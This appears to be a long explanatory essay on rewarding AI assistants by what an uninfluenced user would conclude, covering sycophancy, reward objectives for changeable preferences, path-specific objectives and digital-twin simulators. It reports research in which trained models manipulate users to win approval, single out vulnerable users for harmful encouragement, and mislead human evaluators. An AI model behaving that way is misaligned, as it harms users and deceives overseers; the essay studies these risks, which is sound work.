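# Judging AI by What an Uninfluenced Person Would Conclude, over Long and Open-Ended Interactions

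## What is a judge the AI never influenced?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human approval. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and then to imitate examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as a loop: the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. People supply some of those ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they compare answers and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The assistant then trains on the second model's scores, because asking a person every time would cost too much. Developers now use other signals too, but human feedback is still central,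 as Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude.

OpenAI also uses approval as a test before a launch. It gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at measures including how often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A *policy* is the rule that determines what an AI does in each situation, such as how it replies to each message. The *reward* is the number that training is designed to raise. The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgment the reward is based on, such as a user clicking thumbs up or down, a paid rater, or another AI model. The *horizon* is the number of turns, or the length of time, over which someone predicts or judges an interaction. If each reply is scored separately, without counting anything that happens later, the horizon is one reply.

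### Why approval rewards changing the approver

Approval depends on the person judging as well as the answer, and the assistant's words influence that person. The assistant can therefore get a better rating either by doing better by the person's existing standards or by shifting their standards, beliefs, or mood until what it did looks good. Training on approval can't distinguish between the two.

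*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to aim for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries, which satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

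In Carroll and colleagues' second example, Bob dislikes conspiracy material and would score the first showing of it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores every later showing at +100. If Bob scores each showing as he feels at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the AI has an incentive to convert him once the horizon reaches three showings. If the converted Bob scores the whole sequence, including the first showing, the incentive exists even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to this second way of scoring, since people rate a finished answer after it has already influenced them, and they call the arrangement a "carte blanche" for influence.

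*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained small language models on thumbs-up clicks from simulated users. In one scenario, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. Another result is harder to dismiss. In therapy-style chats where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to pick those users out and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. These conversations lasted only one or two turns. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so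 the experiments don't show what a year of such incentives would do.

A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

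Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations where distortion visibly took place, approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's script against their own values, which they often regretted. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, and most of them went on believing it. Low approval seems to warn of distortion only when the user can still see that something went wrong.

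These are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Any answer would be a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened to the same person if something had been different.

### Two judges and a restaurant

One remedy is to stop asking the person the AI has been working on. The ideal replacement is the *uninfluenced person*: the user as they would have been had the AI under evaluation never acted on them. If that person's verdict sets the reward, the assistant can still change the user, but it gains nothing by doing so. (What "never acted on them" should mean exactly, whether no AI at all or some other baseline, is a choice with consequences of its own.)

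A related proposal, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is to ask an AI for the probability of a future event on the assumption that its answer will have no effect, for instance because someone deletes the answer immediately. The prediction then cannot be self-fulfilling.

The uninfluenced person doesn't exist, so developers need a substitute. One option is a *simulator*, a model that predicts what a person would say, choose or conclude, used here to predict the user without the AI. The other is a *held-out evaluator*, a real person whom the developers keep apart from the AI during the interaction and who judges the outcome afterwards. The evaluator gives a real human judgment, but not the user's own, which only the simulator tries to predict.

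In a simple case, a man asks an assistant for an Italian restaurant with a gluten-free menu, gets a recommendation and clicks thumbs-up before eating there. He doesn't yet know whether the advice was good.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test much like this. The assistant sees the prices and eight features of three restaurants, while the user has to rely on the assistant for the features. A choice that fails the user's requirement scores −1, and choosing nowhere scores 0. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable place divided by the price the user pays. If the cheapest restaurant with the menu costs $45 and the man ends up at a $75 one that also has it, the advice scores 0.6. When the assistant was trained on ratings given straight after the chat, satisfaction went up and this score went down.

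A shopping version of the study had 200 human participants. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the product met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. Their regret rate was 64%, compared with 23% for people whose assistant was trained on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome. This second training method resembles using an uninfluenced judge because it corrects what the evaluator knows about the result, but it differs because the evaluator has still been through the conversation.

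To simulate the uninfluenced diner, we could give a model the reviews he wrote before he ever used the assistant, describe the restaurant, and ask what he would think of it. *AgentSociety Challenge* (Yan, Shang et al., 2025) reports on a contest with 295 teams. One track set nearly this task: predict the star rating and review that a particular person would give a particular item, using data from Yelp, Amazon and Goodreads. The best entries looked up the person's past reviews and the item's details and put both into a language model's prompt. One of them also used the person's and the item's average ratings to stabilize its predictions.

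A firm requirement like a gluten-free menu makes the job easier still. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants for each. The simulator's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results show agreement with a crowd in a few cases where the customer's needs were spelled out, and one man's taste in pasta is harder to predict. But the simulator is good enough to judge whether a restaurant met his stated needs at a fair price.

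The held-out evaluator has an even simpler job. A stranger reads the man's request, the menu and the bill. If the menu has nothing gluten-free, the advice was bad, however charming the conversation was. This judge is also harder to game. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the outside rater who will score it, so it can't exploit that rater's particular weaknesses and has to use tricks that work on people in general.

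Such tricks exist, though. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and showed them the model's argument for it. After RLHF the model was barely more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. For computer programs, which people had ten minutes each to check, the increase was about 18 points. These evaluators had never chatted with the model, but they still read its arguments. The restaurant judge should therefore see the menu and the bill, but not the assistant's argument for the restaurant.

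Outside raters also disagree with one another and with users on questions of taste. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), one measure of the reliability of satisfaction ratings was 0.69 for a pooled panel and 0.30 for a single rater. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that users sided with the minority of outside raters in about a third of conversations. So a sensible developer would ask several strangers, mostly about things they can check. With those precautions, both judges handle the restaurant case well.

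### Mara's year

In an invented example, a nurse named Mara talks with an assistant for twelve months about leaving nursing to open a shop. They have 300 conversations of ten messages each, or 3,000 messages in all. By the end she has left nursing, and she says she is glad she did.

If Mara's approval sets the reward, the assistant did very well. It may really have done well, by helping a tired woman work out something she had wanted for years. Or it may have met every doubt with encouragement until she stopped having doubts. Either way, Mara would sincerely say the same thing in month twelve.

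Cases like this are common enough to matter. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", far more than they had a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that when users handed value-laden decisions to Claude, careers were the second most common topic, after personal relationships. They also warn that small distortions compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. But their method examines each conversation separately, so Mara's year would count as 300 chats, each of which might be harmless.

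To judge that year, an uninfluenced judge needs four things that came almost free with the restaurant.

Simulating a judge the AI never influenced requires an accurate long prediction. The diner's simulator had to predict one reaction to one meal, while Mara's has to predict a year without the assistant: whom she would have talked to instead, how she would have taken a run of bad shifts, whether she would have priced a lease, and what she would have thought of it all by the end. The simulator's guess about April builds on its guess about March.

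It also needs a way to separate causes. A man's diet is unlikely to change between asking for a restaurant and sitting down in it, but a nurse's feelings about nursing can change a great deal in a year without any AI involved. In Mara's case, this *natural drift*, the change that would have happened anyway, is mixed with *induced change*, the part the AI caused. Attributing all of the change to the assistant would blame it for natural drift, while attributing none of it would excuse any influence the assistant had.

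The question must also have a definite answer. "Would he have been happy with that dinner?" more or less has one. It is less clear that "What would Mara have concluded about leaving?" does. Without the assistant, she might have decided to stay, left for a different job, or never considered leaving, and the outcome could depend on a chance conversation in a hospital corridor.

The judge also needs enough context. In the restaurant case, that context fits on a page. A stranger assessing Mara's decision could read all 3,000 messages between her and the assistant and still not know about her savings, her colleagues or what she is like after a night shift, unless she had mentioned them.

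## Which uninfluenced person should do the judging?

After a single message, it hardly matters how a developer defines Mara "without the assistant". She could be Mara just before she read the reply, Mara if no reply had come, or Mara if some other program had answered, and these are nearly the same person. After twelve months, the three versions might disagree about whether she should still be a nurse, so anyone who wants an uninfluenced judge has to choose one of them.

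### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model for this choice by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP has a set of possible situations, a set of actions the AI can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next situation, and a single reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

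A single reward function can only represent a person whose standards never change. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions, one for each *cognitive state* θ (theta) the person can be in. The cognitive state includes anything inside the person that affects how they score a step, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, and both can depend on what the AI does. The AI can therefore change θ, which can change how the person scores the same step.

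Write R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, where the AI took action aₜ in situation sₜ and situation sₜ₊₁ followed. The person's actual cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₕ at the end, where h is the horizon. Σₜ means adding up over all the steps, from 0 to h−1. A developer could then train the AI to maximize the expected value of any of these totals:

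- Initial reward: Σₜ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Real-time reward: Σₜ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final reward: Σₜ R(θₕ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Natural-shifts reward: Σₜ Σ P(θₜ = θ | no action) × R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In the last formula, P(θₜ = θ | no action) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the AI did nothing throughout. The inner sum averages the scores the person would give in every possible state, weighted by these probabilities.

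Under initial reward, Mara as she was before the first conversation scores the whole year. Under real-time reward, she scores each month as she feels that month. Under final reward, Mara as she is in month twelve scores the whole year. Under natural-shifts reward, the judge for June is Mara as she would have been in June if the assistant had done nothing. So only initial and natural-shifts reward use an uninfluenced judge.

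Initial, real-time and natural-shifts reward have the same formula when the horizon is one step, because the person has had no time to change before step 0. They differ only over longer horizons. Final reward differs from them even at one step, because the person scores the step after it has affected them.

### Bob's scores

Bob, who would score his first conspiracy video at −100 and every later one at +100, shows how far they separate. In full, the example also needs scores for leaving him alone. Unconverted Bob gives that +10 and converted Bob gives it −100. Leaving him alone also returns him to his old views. These are the totals if the AI always shows him conspiracies, followed by the totals if it never does:

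| Objective | 1 step | 3 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −100 / +10 | −300 / +30 | −1,200 / +120 |
| Real-time reward | −100 / +10 | +100 / +30 | +1,000 / +120 |
| Final reward | +100 / +10 | +300 / +30 | +1,200 / +120 |
| Natural-shifts reward | −100 / +10 | −300 / +30 | −1,200 / +120 |

Both uninfluenced judges protect Bob at every horizon, which seems to support the whole idea. They give identical totals here because Bob wouldn't have changed on his own.

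Initial reward and natural-shifts reward lead to different plans if Bob is already a believer when the interaction begins. Under initial reward, the AI should show him conspiracy videos at every step and convert him again if he drifts back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Under natural-shifts reward, the believer scores only the first step, because Bob would have gone back to his old views if left alone. The best plan over three steps is one more conspiracy video and then nothing, for a total of +120.

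Someone could defend real-time reward by saying that Bob's −100 must be wrong. If he really dreads becoming a believer, the penalty should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which is a strong assumption. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced, scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But over twelve steps, leaving the person alone totals 60, while influencing them for eleven steps and leaving them alone on the last totals 225, so real-time reward favors influence that neither self wants.

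A harder problem is that the scores don't determine which Bob is right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energized Diana scores the nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with the energized Diana and the unconverted Bob. A formula that uses only the scores and the transitions can't support both judgments. The developer has to decide on grounds outside the model whether Mara's year was more like Bob's or Diana's.

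### The writer's curse

Initial reward and natural-shifts reward work well for Bob but badly for Derek, whose case Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit and call the "writer's curse".

Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues this on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate living as a poet. Under initial reward, Derek as he was on the first day scores every step, and he approves of the poetry, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep him there. After he becomes a poet, Derek would score each further step at −10, but those scores don't count toward the total. A longer horizon therefore makes him miserable for longer, and the AI has no reason to avoid this.

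Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek. Left alone, he would never have become a poet and found out that he hates it, so the judge is still the ambitious man he was on the first day. This is awkward for anyone hoping to rely on an uninfluenced judge, because the AI's influence taught Derek something true about himself that the judge, without that influence, doesn't know.

The same thing happens with clickbait. A user enjoys a misleading headline at first, then becomes disillusioned with the whole feed. A judge who has only seen ordinary news never becomes disillusioned, so under initial or natural-shifts reward the best policy is to serve clickbait at every step.

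Real-time reward works in Derek's case, since the AI has to count his unhappiness, but it fails in Bob's. Final reward fails in both. Mara could end up in Derek's position too. Suppose that before the first conversation she had a romantic picture of running a shop. If the Mara of that time scored the assistant, it would get a high score for getting her into the shop and keeping her there, even if she was miserable by month nine.

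### Taking away the incentive

A different approach only removes the AI's reason to change what Mara wants, without trying to say what she should want. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into a part that is fairly easy to score, such as how much money someone has, and *delicate state*, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are their example of delicate state, and Mara's feelings about nursing would be another.

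A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate state. To calculate it, the designers set the delicate state to what it would have been under some default action, and let the rest of the world respond to what the AI actually did. The AI then can't gain anything by changing the delicate state.

In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does that and earns 10. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position at "on the path", pushing them gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. By analogy, an assistant trained like this wouldn't talk Mara out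 of nursing to earn a better score, but if she left for her own reasons, it would help her find a lease.

A long horizon also causes trouble here because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments can identify path-specific effects over one time step but not over several. Suppose the assistant helps Mara price a lease in March. The price affects her finances, which should count, and her feelings about leaving, which shouldn't. To score the assistant in April, the designers need a Mara whose finances have been affected by the price but whose feelings haven't. No experiment can produce this Mara, so they would have to simulate her or make extra assumptions.

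The method also fails to distinguish between changing Mara's mind with an honest figure for the rent and changing it with flattery. The designers could avoid this by classing her beliefs about rent as ordinary state, but then the assistant would have a reason to manipulate them. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

An AI with no incentive to influence someone can still influence them. The method is only safe if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with a simulated article recommender. Training with path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.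 The views of someone who talks to an assistant 300 times about leaving her job may well be unstable in this sense.

Carroll and colleagues class path-specific objectives with natural-shifts reward, so Derek's problem carries over as well.

### Uninfluenced by what?

All of these methods except real-time and final reward need a *no-influence baseline*, an alternative course of events in which the AI hasn't influenced the person who judges. Farquhar and colleagues suggest constructing this baseline by simulating a trusted default policy, using a known rule for how the person tends to change, or assuming the person stays as they were at the start.

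Freezing Mara as she was at the start is the easiest option, since she really existed and someone could have asked her what she wanted. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it where the designers expect relatively little change, and it works fine for choosing a restaurant. Over a year, it means ignoring everything that happens to her, including a run of bad shifts that would have changed her mind with no AI involved. If she began the year determined to stay in nursing, the assistant gets its best score by keeping her there. Monthly snapshots don't fix this, because by the second one the assistant has had a month to influence her, and she may want what it led her to want, just as Bob, once converted, would ask to stay converted.

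Even the first snapshot isn't entirely free of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form their preferences while answering a question, so its wording can change their answer. If a developer asks Mara in the first week whether she is "stuck" in nursing, the question has arguably already begun to influence her.

If the baseline is an inactive AI, the judge is Mara after a year in which the assistant did nothing, including any changes she would have gone through naturally. This is easy to picture for one reply, where she sends a message and gets no answer. It's rather strange for 300 conversations, because nobody keeps writing to a silent program for a year. She would call her sister, join a forum, or download a competing app, and which of these she did could matter more than the silence. Some systems also have no way to be inactive.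 A recommender has to put something on the screen, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues had to pick ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice they admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

So a developer might prefer a replacement AI. The judge would then be Mara after a year with a plain assistant that answers her questions about rent and otherwise stays out of the decision. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trustworthy default policy the most principled choice, if the designers can simulate the whole system well enough. Social media researchers have had the same problem. Carroll and colleagues list some of the baselines those researchers have tried, including newest-first feeds, other recommenders and, in a 2022 recommender experiment, random recommendations.

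Using a replacement AI for one reply only changes which paragraph Mara reads, but over a year the replacement gradually influences the Mara who does the judging. If it flatters her about as much as the assistant under test does, both versions of Mara end up in the same shop, and the developer measures almost no influence.

The widest baseline is a society with no AI in it. After one message, this baseline gives about the same result as one where the assistant stays silent. After a year, Mara's hospital might schedule its shifts differently, her sister would be getting advice from other people, and the market for small shops might differ. Comparing the Mara in that society with the real one could help a government learn how AI affects people's careers. But it's a poor basis for a reward, because much of the difference would come from systems that Mara's assistant doesn't control. Kanwal and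 Tran also argue that people form preferences through whatever tools, media and company they have, so Mara would still be influenced by these without AI.

The replacement AI seems the most usable of these baselines for a case like Mara's. But the developer would have to call the result "Mara with a different assistant", which is weaker than an uninfluenced Mara.

### Too permissive or too cautious

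Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including some designed to do better than the four above. One of these, constrained real-time reward, allows only policies under which the person's θ develops exactly as it would without the AI. This spares both Bob and Derek, but in most of the examples it does so by making inaction the only acceptable policy.

The most interesting proposal, ParetoUD, does allow influence, provided that every self the person could become would score the AI's policy at least as highly as an inactive AI. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

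Mara's assistant could help her on the same terms if every possible Mara thought another year of indecision was the worst outcome. But if one possible Mara is a contented nurse who would hate to have left, her veto stops the assistant from encouraging Mara to choose the shop. There are more selves a person could become over a year than over an afternoon, and each has a veto, so the rule will tend to become more cautious as the period gets longer. For Bob, it already permits only leaving him alone.

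The other two objectives have problems too. Scoring one step at a time still rewards clickbait. Choosing a single "correct" self to score everything means that someone has to defend the choice, and even then the AI may push the person away from that self, as it does with Derek. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward unwanted influence in some cases or are too cautious to be practical. They assume that the designers know every reward function and how each one changes, so better data about people wouldn't solve the problem. Their toy examples use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

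Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People often help each other through changes of heart without a theory of which self counts, and the help is usually acceptable. Societies have also learned to live with impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. An AI might therefore be able to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. This hope is reasonable, but the paper has no procedure for recognizing an acceptable trade-off. A developer scoring Mara's year would still have to choose which version of Mara should judge it, and justify that choice to people who would have chosen another.

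## How well can a model predict one judgment by one person?

Suppose the developer has chosen a baseline for Mara and now needs a simulator to stand in for her. The simulator should be able to predict one of her answers before anyone relies on it to simulate her over a year. The developer could ask Mara in her first week whether she would take a pay cut to leave nursing, withhold her answer from the simulator, and check whether the simulator predicts it. Researchers have run tests like this on thousands of people.

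### Building a twin and testing it

A *digital twin* is a simulator of one real person. The builder usually makes it by putting information about the person into an existing general language model's prompt and asking the model to answer as that person would.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then asked each participant's "twin", an AI simulation of that person, questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes and backgrounds. They removed any questions that the interview had already asked, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of those that remained, and enough information to infer the answers to about four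 in ten. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the prompted twins:

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% |
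| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' data and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is the fair upper limit to expect of a model, because people misread questions, change their minds, or have no settled view and just pick something. If Mara would answer the pay-cut question differently in two weeks, a twin that misses her first answer may be no further from it than her own second answer would be.

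A model's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always gave the usual answer would be right 90% of the time. Still, a simulator that agreed with Mara as often as she agrees with herself on a retest would be good enough for most purposes.

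Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the retest figure. The 2024 version of the interview study became known for a ratio of about 85%, and the new figures give 92%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so these ratios are less impressive than they sound. The best prompted twin closes about two thirds of the gap between the demographic twin's accuracy and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

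That is progress, but it doesn't extend to everything people do. The same participants also played five economic games with incentives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the twins with interviews and surveys, 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone, and 0.21 for the participants' own retest. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake. Quitting a job is probably more like the games than the survey.

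### Knowing the crowd and knowing the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes in total, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

The accuracy score depends on the distance between the person's answer and the answer from their "twin", a model simulating them. On a scale from 1 to 7, if the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible points and scores 0.833. Information about the person raised the average score only slightly. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for the model given no information about the person. Random answers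 scored 0.629.

A score like this mostly reflects knowledge of how people in general answer. To see whether the twins captured individuals, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. The correlation is higher when people who answered higher than others have twins that answered higher than other twins. A perfect match would be 1 and no relationship would be 0. The average was 0.197, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. Demographics alone gave 0.145.

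Twins can do better on one measure without doing better on the other. In one of the paper's examples, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic data might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full personal data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair of twins puts the two people in the right order.

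The 2024 interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it measured that correlation across many questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving higher ratings to the things nearly everyone rates higher.

Peng and colleagues' twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't raise the average correlation above 0.232. Park and colleagues' twins did better on a similar check, agreeing with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The interviews and the newer model may both have helped. But Park and colleagues' main test used an established survey, while Peng and colleagues wrote many new questions.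 An uninfluenced judge would often face new questions too.

In the 19 studies, correlations were also lower when a question asked for a positive or negative evaluation, as a verdict on an AI does. The twins were friendlier to technology than the people were. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online targeting less intrusive. A simulated Mara might therefore judge the assistant less harshly than the real Mara would, even if the assistant had never influenced either of them.

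Twins can have these faults and still get averages right. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain this by imagining simulated answers that match the human ones perfectly as a group, then shuffling them among the people. Shuffling keeps the average the same but removes all information about who gave which answer. If 70 of 100 people say yes, a model that assigns 70 yeses at random gets the percentage exactly right but matches only about 58 of the individuals, fewer than the 70 it would match by always saying yes.

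Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested real twins on behavioral experiments. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. New human answers can correct an error in the average, but they can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

Accurate averages might be enough for a developer who wants to know whether an assistant makes nurses in general more likely to quit. But to reward the assistant for what it did in Mara's conversations, the developer needs a simulator that captures how she differs from other nurses. Williams and colleagues also trained an assistant that encouraged harm mainly in the 2% of users who would reward it, and twins that lean toward the typical person could easily miss those users.

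### Twins that meet strangers

Without the assistant, Mara would have talked to other people about her job, so her simulator has to produce conversations as well as answers. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately.

Ye and colleagues used CANDOR, a collection of video calls between strangers. Each call lasted at least 25 minutes, and afterwards the two people rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. Ye and colleagues set aside 355 calls between 710 different people. For each person, they wrote a card listing age, sex, education and personality scores, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from that person's other calls. One language model played both people in a pair, seeing only the speaker's card at each turn, and each simulated pair met four times.

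After each simulated call, the model answered the liking question as each person. Ye and colleagues averaged these ratings over both people and all four meetings, and found a correlation of 0.277 with the real pair's average. When the same model answered the question from the transcript of the real call, the correlation was 0.321. The difference is small enough to be chance, so simulating the conversation seems to have lost little of the information the model could use. When the model used a different pair's simulated call, the correlation disappeared.

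The 0.277 comes from a second, exploratory round, run after the researchers had seen the first results and fixed some problems. The first round, planned in advance, gave 0.231. A simple regression on questionnaires and each person's ratings from other calls reached 0.330 with no conversation. After removing what the regression already predicted, the simulated calls still had a correlation of 0.156, so they contained some information that the regression lacked.

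These figures are for pairs, and a pair's average can be right when both individual predictions are wrong. If Ana rates Ben 7 and Ben rates Ana 5, but their twins give 5 and 7, the average is still exactly right. So Ye and colleagues checked, for the 223 pairs with unequal ratings, whether the twins' ratings correctly showed who had liked the other more. They did in 53 to 54% of pairs, which isn't reliably better than a coin toss. Comparing how generously the two people had rated earlier partners gave the right answer in 56%. The twins also rated partners between 4.3 and 4.5 on average, while real people gave 6.0.

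Ye and colleagues conclude that a twin can imitate its owner in conversation but can't yet reproduce its owner's judgment. The main evidence is that the model predicted ratings only modestly better from real transcripts than from simulated calls, so most of the difficulty must arise when it turns a conversation into a rating. Some of that difficulty may not reflect poor judgment, though. The model received only text, without faces or tones of voice, and most people gave high ratings, which left little variation to predict.

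To make the twins sound more like their owners, Ye and colleagues trained the model further on people's speech and adjusted its internal activity to suit each person. With both changes, the correlation fell to 0.094, and the altered twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls. Including the owner's average past rating in the prompt brought the twins' ratings up to a realistic level, but the model relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's average, the correlation with the owner's real ratings fell almost to zero.

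A learned appraisal step raised the pair correlation for the simulated calls from 0.277 to 0.378. After a call, the model answered seven questions as the twin, such as whether it felt liked and whether it would talk to the partner again. A small regression, fitted on 574 other real calls, then predicted the rating a person would give from these answers, the owner's personality scores and the owner's past ratings.

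Much of the improvement came from using past ratings properly. In the main planned comparison, adding the twin's answers raised the correlation with individual ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, and the uncertainty interval for that gain just reaches zero. The new step correctly identified who liked whom more in about 61% of pairs, but it did equally well without the twin's answers. It had learned how generously each person usually rates, and Ye and colleagues think that learning a person's taste will take more than the one to three past ratings they had for each.

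*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar result for moral choices. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved the models' predictions, while a small neural network fitted to the same decisions reached 76 to 82% accuracy. The decisions therefore contained useful information about the person that the language models did not pick up from the prompt.

For Mara, this suggests collecting her past judgments, especially of jobs and advice, and training a model on them instead of just adding them to a prompt. But her simulator could also get the conversation wrong before it predicts her judgment. In a pilot study of negotiations, Ye and colleagues' model predicted liking with a correlation of 0.523 from real conversations but only 0.159 from simulated ones. These were all single conversations, with nothing carried over to the next.

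### Relatives and patients

Hospitals relied on this kind of prediction long before language models existed. When a patient can't make decisions, a relative often has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgment*. To test how well relatives do this, researchers ask a patient a hypothetical question, such as whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if they were in a lasting coma. The researchers separately ask the relative to predict the patient's answer.

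*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes. The finding about discussion may be too pessimistic. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes two studies from the 1990s in which talking about the patient's preferences, or hearing the patient discuss their values, was associated with better predictions. Across that review's studies, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

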